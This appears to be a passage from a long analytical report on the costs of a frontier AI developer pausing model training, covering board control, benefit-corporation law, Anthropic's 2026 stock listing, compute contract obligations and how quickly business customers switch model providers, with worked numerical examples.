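Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who appoint the chief executive. Investors who wanted to end a pause would need enough votes to replace most of the board. The new directors could then order training to resume or find a chief executive who would resume it. At several frontier developers, outside investors don't have those votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control most of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of them at Meta.

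Anthropic splits control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors (Vonk, 2026, *Anthropic goes public*). The seven co-founders jointly own a company that elects the other three and holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares. Members of the public get one vote per share, but Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome". *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that issuing more shares would not reduce the founders' percentage of the votes.

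Therefore, no outside investor can vote out an Anthropic board for ordering a pause. But if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders. A pause that divided the founders could give investors real influence over shareholder votes, although the trust would still choose most of the directors.

Employees receive a special class of share that lets them vote on a few narrow matters, and Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Directors who ordered a pause that both groups opposed would be in much the same position as OpenAI's board in 2023.

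The trust cannot order a pause itself, because it has no authority over daily management or strategy. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its published rules tying required safeguards to its models' capabilities, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment and the plans based on it are adequate. Rohan Sharma (2026) notes an exception in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. The board and the trust must both approve if Anthropic wants to proceed largely because its models add little to the risks that other developers already create. Anthropic's rules therefore require extra scrutiny of reasoning close to the common argument against slowing down alone.

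OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has more explicit safety powers. It appoints and can remove the commercial company's directors. Under terms agreed with the two attorneys general in 2025, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, whereas Anthropic's directors have to weigh their company's mission against shareholders' returns.

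The committee's clearest power is over releases, and its authority to stop a training run is less certain. When the new structure began, almost all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so largely the same people ran the company and oversaw it.

### Suing the directors

Courts in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, rarely overturn a business decision that directors made honestly and with adequate information. Directors of an ordinary company can still lose in court if they openly disregard shareholders' financial interests. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down a measure that the controlling owners of Craigslist, an advertising site, had defended as protecting its community-minded culture. Directors of an ordinary AI company would be wise to justify a pause as a way to avoid ruinous accidents and lawsuits, and not only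 as a service to humanity.

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors can also give the second reason. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity in the long term. Delaware law protects the directors' decision on how to balance these interests if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that no person of sound judgement would approve.

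A board might respond to a bad safety test by ordering a six-week pause that costs shareholders $17 billion. A shareholder lawsuit would probably fail if the directors had studied the test results, estimated the cost and recorded why they thought the pause was worthwhile. The law sets no maximum on the loss a board's decision can cause. An indefinite halt with no evidence behind it would be harder to defend, because a court could ask what the directors had weighed against the cost.

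Shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors balance profit against public benefit if they own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Enforcing the rules of Anthropic's trust is much harder. According to Sharma, outside shareholders must hold at least 10 percent of the ordinary voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the case. If the ordinary voting shares made up half of Anthropic's value, 10 percent of them would cost about $75 billion at the price the company set for its listing.

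Benefit-corporation law protects directors who decide not to pause as much as those who decide to pause. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit, so a member of the public who thinks Anthropic is moving too fast cannot use the law to make it stop.

Shareholders in a listed company can also sue if the company misled them and its share price fell when the truth came out. Concealing a pause might be grounds for such a claim, but the pause itself would not be. Companies therefore have a legal reason to warn investors that safety could cost them money.

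### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It had expected to sell them for $70 to $78 each but set the price at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The first trade, at $111.50, briefly put its value above $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The shares closed at $88.91 the next day. The final sale came to 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), or about $94 billion.

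Anthropic had warned the buyers that safety might come before profit. In a letter published with the prospectus, the founders kept the option of moving more slowly to make their systems safer, even if this put the company at a competitive disadvantage. They gave the example of a model they had held back because it was too capable at hacking. Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to protect it from theft. It warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and affect revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

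Before the listing, Axios wrote that the company's legal duty to balance profit against other goals could lead some investors to pay less for its shares. A price above the expected range does not suggest a large discount, but nobody can know what the shares would have sold for if the company were an ordinary corporation.

The buyers' enthusiasm shows that they could accept the possibility of modest delays, but it is poor evidence that they would accept a long pause, because other parts of the filing suggested that the company would not pause. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz also thought the company played down how much it was willing to sacrifice for safety. Investors who bought shares on that basis could reasonably be surprised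 by a year-long halt.

A listed company must report results every quarter, and SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* raised the prospect of "brutal quarterly earnings calls" if rivals pull ahead. Investors can complain on those calls and sell their shares, but they cannot replace the board. Amodei promised on the day of the listing that business pressure would not set the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). That promise was easy to make that day because the shares opened 34 percent above their offer price.

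OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, which lets regulators review its documents before the public sees them. It does not seem to have published a filing by early December, so there are no OpenAI risk factors to compare with Anthropic's. Altman told staff in June to expect a listing "within the next year", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026). But the company said it might wait, because some things it wanted to do, which it did not name, were "likely easier as a private company". A costly pause could well be easier without a daily share price, but a private company still has to explain it to investors in its next funding round.

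### What a six-week delay costs shareholders

A company's shares are worth what investors expect it to earn in future, with a discount for having to wait. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and its investors want a return of 15 percent a year. If a pause makes all its future income and spending arrive six weeks late and changes nothing else, the company's value in billions of dollars becomes

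1,000 × e^(−0.15 × 6/52) ≈ 983

The loss is about 1.7 percent, or $17 billion. On the same assumptions, a three-month delay would cost about $37 billion and a year's delay $139 billion.

This simple version leaves out two things that partly offset each other. Staff and suppliers still expect payment during a pause, so each $1 billion a week spent unproductively could add $6 billion to the loss. But customers keep paying for existing models, so not all of the company's income is delayed.

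A forum commenter who imagined a pause at Anthropic guessed that it would reduce the company's value by about $2 billion a day. Over six weeks that comes to $84 billion, or 8.4 percent of a $1 trillion company. The delay alone cannot explain a loss that large, since investors would have to require a return of about 76 percent a year. The delay accounts for about $17 billion, and the remaining $67 billion reflects investors' fear that the company will permanently lose its position. If losing its position would halve the company's value, a $67 billion drop implies that investors think the pause made losing it about 13 percentage points more likely.

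The $2 billion is one person's guess about a severe crisis, and real losses would not be spread evenly across days. Investors would mark the shares down on the news, based on how long they expected the pause to last, and the price would then move as those expectations changed. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Yet Anthropic's shares rose on the day he disclosed a delay of at least that length (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

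Even the larger loss would do little to stop a $1 trillion company from raising money. To raise $50 billion, it would have to give new investors 4.8 percent of the company at its original value, or 5.2 percent after a fall of $84 billion. Existing owners would dislike the extra dilution but could bear it.

The effect on staff could be more serious. In the earlier worked example, a 1.7 percent fall in the value of employees' shares would raise the tipping point only from 70 to 72 percent, but an 8.4 percent fall would raise it to 84 percent. So if a board convinces investors that a pause will be short and that the company will still be competitive afterwards, it also makes it easier to keep its researchers.

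### Safe Superintelligence

Some investors have funded an AI company that had no product to sell. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 to build a safe superintelligent system, and planned to release no other product first. The founders said that this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. They raised $1 billion within three months and about $2 billion more in April 2025, at a reported valuation of $32 billion, still without a product.

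These investors did not insist on early revenue or regular releases, which shows that investors do not always demand products quickly. But they had not agreed to slow research either, since the founders promised to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. The company is therefore a poor test of whether investors would tolerate a pause in training.

The sums were also small for the industry. At the rate OpenAI was losing money in 2025, $3 billion would last less than two months. Investors who can risk a few hundred million dollars on a famous scientist may not fund a paused company that needs tens of billions. Safe Superintelligence's backers also knew the plan before they invested, whereas a developer that has sold shares on the promise of rapid growth would be changing its plan afterwards. Having patient investors also did not stop a rival from recruiting Daniel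 Gross, the company's co-founder and first chief executive. He left in mid-2025 and joined Meta, which had earlier tried to buy the whole company.

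## Compute contracts that must be paid during a pause

A developer that stops training still owes its suppliers for the computers it would have trained on. Compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense. It cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue was $11.6 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Much of that spending was fixed in advance. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that this helped Anthropic while it was growing, because sales rose faster than the bills. Compute costs went from about twice revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 percent of revenue a year later. The same contracts would hurt a company whose sales stopped growing.

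### How a developer gets its compute

Frontier developers rent most of their compute, usually from a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that owns the data centres and chips. The largest deals are take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays for an agreed amount of capacity even if it doesn't use it. Anthropic has promised its three main cloud suppliers at least $276.2 billion on such terms, according to a report on its amended listing documents (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Google's share is about $121 billion, Amazon's $110 billion and Microsoft's $45 billion. Anthropic has to pay only as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

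A developer can also lease chips and buildings more directly. Anthropic's partners find the land and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic rents the hardware inside. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. Some of the related power and building contracts last much longer. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) describes 20-year agreements in which the price rises every year and Anthropic pays the full cost of fuel. Developers of power plants and data centres want long contracts because they borrow against them.

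Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute and are also its investors, customers and competitors. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they might "prioritize their own compute needs". OpenAI once relied on Microsoft alone, but has since added other cloud companies and signed chip deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

### How much they have promised

News outlets put Anthropic's compute commitments at between about $400 billion and $800 billion. The totals differ because some count only cloud contracts while others add chip leases or agreements for later years, and because the categories in the company's filing overlap. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) applies the same method to both companies, though it includes upper limits that the buyers may never reach. The table compares its totals with revenue. Anthropic's revenue figure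 for 2025 is from PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), its figure for the latest quarter is from Mowshowitz, and OpenAI's is from the accounts that Cape Fear Advisors used.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Signed compute contracts, November 2026 | $730.4 billion | $671.5 billion |
| Part that the buyer cannot cancel | mostly undisclosed | $441.7 billion |
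| Revenue in 2025 | $13.07 billion | nearly $4.6 billion |
| Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | no figure | $16.8 billion |

About $300 billion of OpenAI's total compute commitments is with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. OpenAI has made no public filing, so outsiders know much less about which contracts it could cancel.

Anthropic's compute contracts total about ten times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate, but they are spread over up to 20 years. A company planning a pause of a few months needs to know how much it must pay in those months.

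### What a three-month pause would waste

Take an invented developer that has committed $30 billion a year to compute, about a third more than Anthropic was spending in spring 2026. It uses 60 percent for training and research and the rest to serve customers. It then stops the training and research for three months:

- Bill for the three months: 30 × 3/12 = $7.5 billion
- Part meant for training and research: 7.5 × 0.6 = $4.5 billion
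- Waste, if half of that part finds another use: 4.5 × 0.5 = $2.25 billion

The 60 percent may be too low. Global Data Center Hub puts Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, which would leave about 73 percent of the total for everything else. At that share, the waste in the example would be $2.7 billion. However, the two sources are evidently not measuring the same thing, because Kahn also reports $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure, which is more than Global Data Center Hub's total.

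The company would have owed the full $7.5 billion even without the pause. If sales hold up, it therefore ends the three months with as much cash as if it had kept training. But it has lost the research that the money was meant to buy, which could reduce its sales later.

The developer could even end up with more cash. Suppose half of the freed compute sits idle and the other half serves paying customers. If each dollar's worth of compute in use brings in one dollar of revenue, the extra sales cover the cost of the idle half. Anthropic was earning a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute of all kinds, although newly freed capacity might earn less than the average.

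The company could also use the compute for safety research. Testing models and studying how they work can take a lot of compute, but a safety team may not be able to use five times its normal share within a week, because it needs people with experiments ready to run. Capabilities staff could help, and the company would waste less compute if it had prepared a list of large safety experiments before the pause.

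### The shortage of September 2026

The example assumes that half of the freed capacity stands idle, but events at OpenAI suggest that this may be too pessimistic for a short pause. On 10 September 2026, a week after launching its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan because it did not have enough compute. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that this plan allowed 20 times as much use as the Plus plan below it and put the most strain on OpenAI's systems.

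OpenAI was turning away people who wanted to pay it $2,400 a year. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) noted at the time that the company had already paused some of its training runs. A developer can evidently pause part of its training and still have more customers than it can serve. But neither report gives the amount of compute the paused runs had been using or states whether OpenAI moved it to Astra, so we can't tell from this episode how much revenue a pause makes possible.

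Such shortages have recurred. OpenAI froze sign-ups to its $20 plan in November 2023 because it was short of compute, and it was short again in 2026 even though its available compute had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". According to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, demand for Anthropic's coding and office products surprised the company in 2026, and it scrambled to find more capacity.

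Moving hardware from research to serving customers also seems feasible. Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips and has spent years building software that assigns each job to suitable hardware.

However, customers do not need the same amount of compute at every hour. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) describes how Anthropic counted usage between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time more heavily against subscribers' allowances, because people in Europe and America were both working during those hours. If capacity is short only during those six hours, freed chips can bring in extra revenue for only a quarter of the day. For the rest of the day, the developer would have to give them work that can wait, such as running safety experiments or processing large batches of documents.

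The rush in September was also for a new model. A developer that paused soon after a successful launch could probably sell much of the capacity it freed, but after a year without a new model it might have trouble selling even the capacity it had always used for customers.

### Whether a supplier could give the capacity to a rival

Google makes its own frontier models, so it could use any chips that a paused Anthropic left idle. But under a take-or-pay contract the buyer pays to have the capacity available, so Google could not normally take it back just because Anthropic had stopped training. The contracts may contain exceptions that outsiders cannot see, since Anthropic redacted large parts of its commercial agreements before publishing them.

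Anthropic could not easily cancel its compute contracts during a pause. AIStockWire reports that it can end its minimum-spend contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier seriously breaches the terms and does not fix the breach, and that it can drop some parts of the Microsoft deal if Microsoft does not deliver them. A pause would be Anthropic's own decision, so it would not meet either condition.

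Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is much easier to end. SpaceX merged in February 2026 with Elon Musk's xAI, an Anthropic competitor that makes the Grok models. In May, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic computing power at its Colossus data centres, a deal it confirmed in its listing document (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Later deals raised the possible total to $120.5 billion. The notice period was still three months when the total was $84.5 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026).

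At the original price, Anthropic was committed to only about $3.75 billion at any one time. A developer facing a long pause could use such a clause to cut its costs. The supplier could use it too, but if SpaceX gave notice on the first day of a three-month pause, it would get the capacity back just as training was about to resume.

SpaceX rented its first Colossus data centre to Anthropic because it had trouble using the site itself. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of delays and mismatched chips when SpaceX tried to connect the site to its other data centres. SpaceX moved Grok's training to Colossus 2, which left much of the older site idle. Google soon became a customer too, agreeing on 5 June to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026).

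Within about a month, SpaceX signed deals to rent spare computing power to two rival AI developers. This is good evidence that the transfer share for compute is high when compute is scarce. SpaceX was not pausing for safety, but a paused developer that sublet its spare capacity to save money would probably find the same buyers.

Such a developer would have to choose between saving money and keeping its compute away from competitors. In the worked example, subletting the idle $2.25 billion of capacity at half price would recover about $1.1 billion but give a rival three months' use of it for research. Leaving it idle would cost more but would serve the purpose of the pause better. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their hardware, so they would probably need a supplier's permission to sublet it. A supplier that is also a rival might offer to reduce the bill in return for using the chips, which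 would likewise save the developer money but give a competitor the compute.

SpaceX has some reason not to take capacity back from a paused customer that keeps paying for chips it isn't using. Musk at first called the Anthropic deal short-term and said that SpaceX might reclaim the computing power. By November, however, SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*), and Musk was warning that renting might be more profitable than developing new AI.

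Rivals can more easily get capacity that nobody has bought yet. In November Musk said Anthropic could seek another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX (IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026)), more than five times what OpenAI had available in 2025. If a pause made Anthropic put off an order like that, a competitor could buy the capacity instead. Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so the competitor would benefit long after a short pause had ended. A company that has the money and expects to resume can avoid this by continuing to order capacity during the pause.

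### When the contracts do bind

Compute contracts become dangerous when a pause lasts long enough for the bills to grow while sales stall. Suppose a developer has revenue of $50 billion and spends $30 billion on compute and $10 billion on everything else, leaving $10 billion. It expects revenue to double the following year, so it has signed contracts that will raise its compute bill to $60 billion. If revenue does double, it will have $30 billion left. If a long pause holds revenue at $50 billion, it will be $20 billion short and will have to draw on its cash or find new investors.

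Anthropic is in a similar position. It told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Kahn notes that many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 its customers had firmly committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, a small fraction of what Anthropic had promised its suppliers. The company has been offering discounts to businesses that commit to a minimum spend over several years, which would also make its revenue safer during a pause.

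Anthropic has kept some flexibility by securing buildings before committing to the chips. In a long pause it could order fewer chips, but it would still owe rent on the buildings and payments under the 20-year power contracts.

Borrowing to pay for compute makes a short pause easier and a long one harder. Broadcom's financing, for example, lets Anthropic pay up to $42 billion of chip rent in notes instead of cash. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that the interest is added to the debt every quarter. The arrangement would save cash during a pause of a few months. But $1 billion of rent paid this way would grow to $1.56 billion if the debt ran for five years:

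1 × (1 + 0.09/4)^20 ≈ 1.56

Notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry a rate of 13 percent, which would bring the same debt to $1.90 billion. A company could repay such debts easily while it was growing, but they would be a heavy burden if growth stopped.

A pause could also put at risk some of the investment that Google and Amazon have promised. Rijo reports that Google can tie part of its money to revenue targets, while part of Amazon's depends on how much computing capacity is in place. Holding back a finished model could put the Google money at risk sooner than a short training pause would, because it directly reduces sales.

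## Customers who switch models, and what falling behind costs

A developer can keep paying for compute through a long pause only if customers keep paying for its models. Customers will leave if a rival's model is better or cheaper and the gain is worth the money, time and risk of switching providers.

### What a business has to change

A simple program sends text to a developer's API and gets text back, so an engineer can switch it to another company's model in an afternoon. Switching is even easier with a gateway, a service that takes requests in one format and passes them to whichever model the customer has chosen, because the customer only has to change a setting. Few businesses seem to use gateways. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that only 3.6 percent of businesses paid for one in August 2026. Ramp handles payments for more than 85,000 American businesses, many of them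 start-ups and technology companies, so the figure for all businesses may be lower.

Most business uses take more work to move to another model. Engineers refine prompts, the standing instructions for a job, by trial and error on one model, and another model may respond to the same words differently. The business then has to rerun its tests and investigate every answer that has become worse. Agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, are the hardest to move because small errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake 82 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, that falls to 67 percent.

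A large company also has to approve the new provider. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business that adds a supplier to hold its data has to notify its own customers, update contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. A company that has promised its old provider a minimum spend may also pay for two models for a while.

These costs give customers less reason to switch when a rival's lead is short. Suppose a business could save $10,000 a month by switching, but the move would take $60,000 of staff time. The business would need six months to recover that cost, so it should stay if it expects its current provider to catch up in three. A paused developer is therefore more likely to keep such customers if they believe its next model is coming.

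API users can leave fastest, because they can move a tenth of their requests to a rival on Monday and the rest on Friday. Tunguz, an investor, describes start-ups that build on whichever model is best one month and switch to another the next.

Companies with seat licences pay a fixed price for each employee who uses the product. They have usually trained their staff and connected the product to internal documents, and the natural time to leave is when the contract is due for renewal. But they can stop increasing their spending sooner, so a developer that fell behind could lose much of its growth from existing customers even if none of them left. PitchBook estimated in June 2026 that Anthropic's existing business customers were spending about 40 percent more than a year earlier, even after subtracting those who had left.

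Consumers can cancel in any month, and they don't have to run tests or get a security department's approval before switching. Only habit and their saved conversations keep them. But someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and letters may not notice that a rival's model has become better at programming.

Opinions differ on how easily Anthropic's customers could leave. In 2026, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed by Morningstar, thought the company still had to create switching costs by embedding its models in clients' work.

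### How many customers leave

Estimates of how many customers leave in a month range from about 1 percent to about 17 percent, largely because they measure different things.

The lowest switching rate comes from Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025), a survey of 150 technical decision-makers at start-ups and large companies between 30 June and 10 July 2025. In the previous year, 11 percent had switched vendor (about 1 percent a month), 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor, and 23 percent had done neither. With only 150 respondents, the true annual switching rate could easily be between 6 and 16 percent. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which the survey named as the new market leader, and in OpenRouter, a gateway.

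The survey may also overstate how loyal customers would be to a paused developer. Two thirds of respondents stayed with a vendor that had given them something new. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45 percent of Anthropic's users were on Claude 4 Sonnet, and the share using Sonnet 3.5 had fallen from 83 to 16 percent. Customers who upgrade this quickly might look to other providers if their own had no better model to offer.

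Market shares changed much faster than the switching rate would suggest. Menlo put OpenAI's share of business use at 50 percent at the end of 2023 and 25 percent in mid-2025. An earlier Menlo report, quoted by Willison (2024), put it at 34 percent in late 2024. Market growth explains most of the difference between the switching rate and the change in shares. Menlo estimated that spending on model APIs rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months. If OpenAI's share of spending matched its share of use, its API sales rose from about $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion while its share fell by nine points. A company can therefore keep its existing customers and still fall behind if new business goes to competitors.

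*Anthropic's breakout month* (Ramp, 2026) used payment records and estimated a higher rate, with about 4 percent of business customers cancelling each month at both OpenAI and Anthropic. That figure includes businesses that had only been trying a product or were closing down, but it misses customers who kept paying while moving most of their work elsewhere.

The highest estimate comes from OpenRouter. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied records of more than 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process, over about a year to November 2025. It grouped users by the month they first used a model and counted how many came back in later months. The most loyal groups started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. About 40 percent of each group were still active in the fifth month, equivalent to losing 17 percent of the remaining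 users every month. People who started using the same models in later months left sooner.

OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more than most. The study also followed individual models, so someone who upgraded to the same developer's next model would look the same as someone who had left for a rival. The 17 percent is therefore probably well above the rate at which ordinary businesses leave a developer.

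Aubakirova and colleagues think that a new model wins lasting users when it is the first that can do a particular job. Those users build their systems around it and have little reason to move. Users who arrive later are often experimenting or have "needs already met elsewhere", according to a16z, the investment firm that co-wrote the study. GPT-4o Mini kept only the users who came at its launch, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never won a loyal group. If Aubakirova and colleagues are right, a developer that releases a model three months late may permanently lose the customers it would have won by being first.

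### Customers with more than one provider

Many businesses already pay more than one AI developer. Ramp found that 79 percent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI in January 2026, and that 16 percent of all businesses paid both, up from 8 percent a year earlier.

The overlap has grown since. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives Ramp's figures for October, when 44.8 percent of businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI and 56.8 percent paid for AI of any kind. The first two figures add up to 28.6 points more than the third, so at least 28.6 percent of businesses paid both companies, or nearly two thirds of Anthropic's customers.

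These businesses have already approved OpenAI as a supplier and signed its terms. They would still have to adapt their prompts and agents, but could move their spending without waiting for a legal or security review. Because the move would not show up as a cancellation, Ramp's 4 percent is less reassuring than it looks. Having two suppliers also makes it easier to come back. Aubakirova and colleagues saw some users of DeepSeek's models leave and return a few months later, apparently after trying the alternatives.

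A developer could also lose a large part of its sales if a fairly small number of customers left. Kharazian reports that 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and that most of these are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services whose spending tends to rise and fall together. They have the engineers to test a rival's model in its first week, though they probably also have the most agents to move to it.

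Most of the lost spending would probably go to other frontier developers, so the transfer share for customers' money is likely to be high. Customers have a third strong option in SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, which raised its share of Ramp's businesses from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in October alone. Open models, which anyone can download and run, take much less of customers' spending. But rivals need spare compute to serve the customers they gain. OpenAI was turning away new subscribers to its $200 plan in September 2026 and could not have absorbed a sudden rush from Anthropic.

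Some customers stop using the most expensive models for reasons unrelated to a rival's lead. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, called the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". Ramp heard from businesses that had made a cheaper model the default for all staff. Often the cheaper model came from the same developer, which kept the customer but lost revenue.

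### What three months behind would cost

A hypothetical developer has revenue of $5 billion a month, close to the $5.65 billion a month that Anthropic averaged in the third quarter of 2026, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). Customers who follow the best model provide 30 percent of the developer's revenue, or $1.5 billion a month, and the other customers stay. A rival takes the lead for three months. The table shows what the first group pays, in billions of dollars, if the developer loses a fifth or a twentieth of the remaining revenue from that group at the start of each month.

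| | 20% leaves each month | 5% leaves each month |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 1.20 | 1.43 |
| Month 2 | 0.96 | 1.35 |
| Month 3 | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Total | 2.93 | 4.06 |
| Loss compared with 4.50 | 1.57 | 0.44 |

If customers leave at 20 percent a month, the developer loses about $1.6 billion, or 10 percent, of the $15 billion it would have earned. At 5 percent a month, it loses about $0.4 billion, or 3 percent. The 20 percent rate is slightly higher than the rate at which OpenRouter's most loyal users leave, and the 5 percent rate is slightly higher than Ramp's cancellation rate.

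The 30 percent is a guess. Kharazian found that the most capable models took 69.5 percent of spending in October 2026, but not everyone who buys a top model will change supplier to get a better one. If 70 percent of revenue did follow the best model, the faster rate would cost $3.7 billion, or 24 percent. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* gives a more pessimistic estimate, which implies a loss of about 40 percent of market share in three months. But in a growing market a company can lose share much faster than it loses revenue, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025.

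Lost growth could cost more than lost customers. Anthropic's monthly revenue was rising by about $580 million each month in the third quarter. If the invented developer expected its monthly revenue to rise by $600 million each month and a rival took half of the increase, its revenue would fall short by $0.3 billion in the first month, $0.6 billion in the second and $0.9 billion in the third. The total shortfall of $1.8 billion is more than it would lose from existing customers, even at the faster rate.

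At the faster rate of switching, monthly revenue is $0.73 billion lower after three months. If the developer then releases the best model and every customer returns, it loses no further revenue, but if none return, it loses another $8.8 billion over the following year.

A price cut could persuade some customers to stay, but the company would also have to give it to many who were not going to leave. Cutting all prices by 10 percent for three months would cost $1.5 billion if customers did not buy more. That is almost as much as the company would lose if customers left at the faster rate, and over three times as much as it would lose at the slower rate. Offering discounts only to large customers who agreed to stay through the next release would make more sense.

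### When the loss begins

The three months in the example are months in which a rival leads, and these may not be the months of a pause. Suppose that a developer released a model on 1 January and plans the next for 1 May. It then stops training for six weeks in February and March, which moves the launch to mid-June. Until 1 May, customers can buy the same model they could have bought without the pause. The delay can lose the developer customers only after that date, and only if a rival has a better model on sale. If a rival does have one for the whole delay, being six weeks behind would cost between $0.15 billion and $0.6 billion at the two rates in the example, not counting lost growth. If the rival's model is not ready until June, the developer is behind for only two weeks.

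Because customers leave only after a delay, steady customer numbers during the training pauses of 2026 are weak evidence of the losses the pauses will eventually cause. A company can use the delay to prepare discounts, improve its existing products or speed up the next launch before customers have any reason to leave.

Now suppose the developer finishes its model on 1 May as planned but holds it back for six weeks. The launch is again in mid-June and customers lose the same thing, but the company has already paid for the training and loses potential revenue every week from the day it decides to wait. It may also miss the chance to be first with a new ability, which matters if early users are the ones who stay.

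A company that holds back a finished model can change its mind in a day and start selling the model if a rival overtakes it, whereas a company that stopped training in February cannot produce one on demand in May. Holding back is therefore less risky for the business than stopping training, but also easier to abandon under pressure.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic provides the best recent example of restraint that directly affected sales. In April 2026 it released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it considered the model too good at hacking for general release. The public version, Fable 5, went on sale on 9 June with safeguards against uses such as hacking, according to The Free Press Journal. For about two months, most customers could not buy Anthropic's best model.

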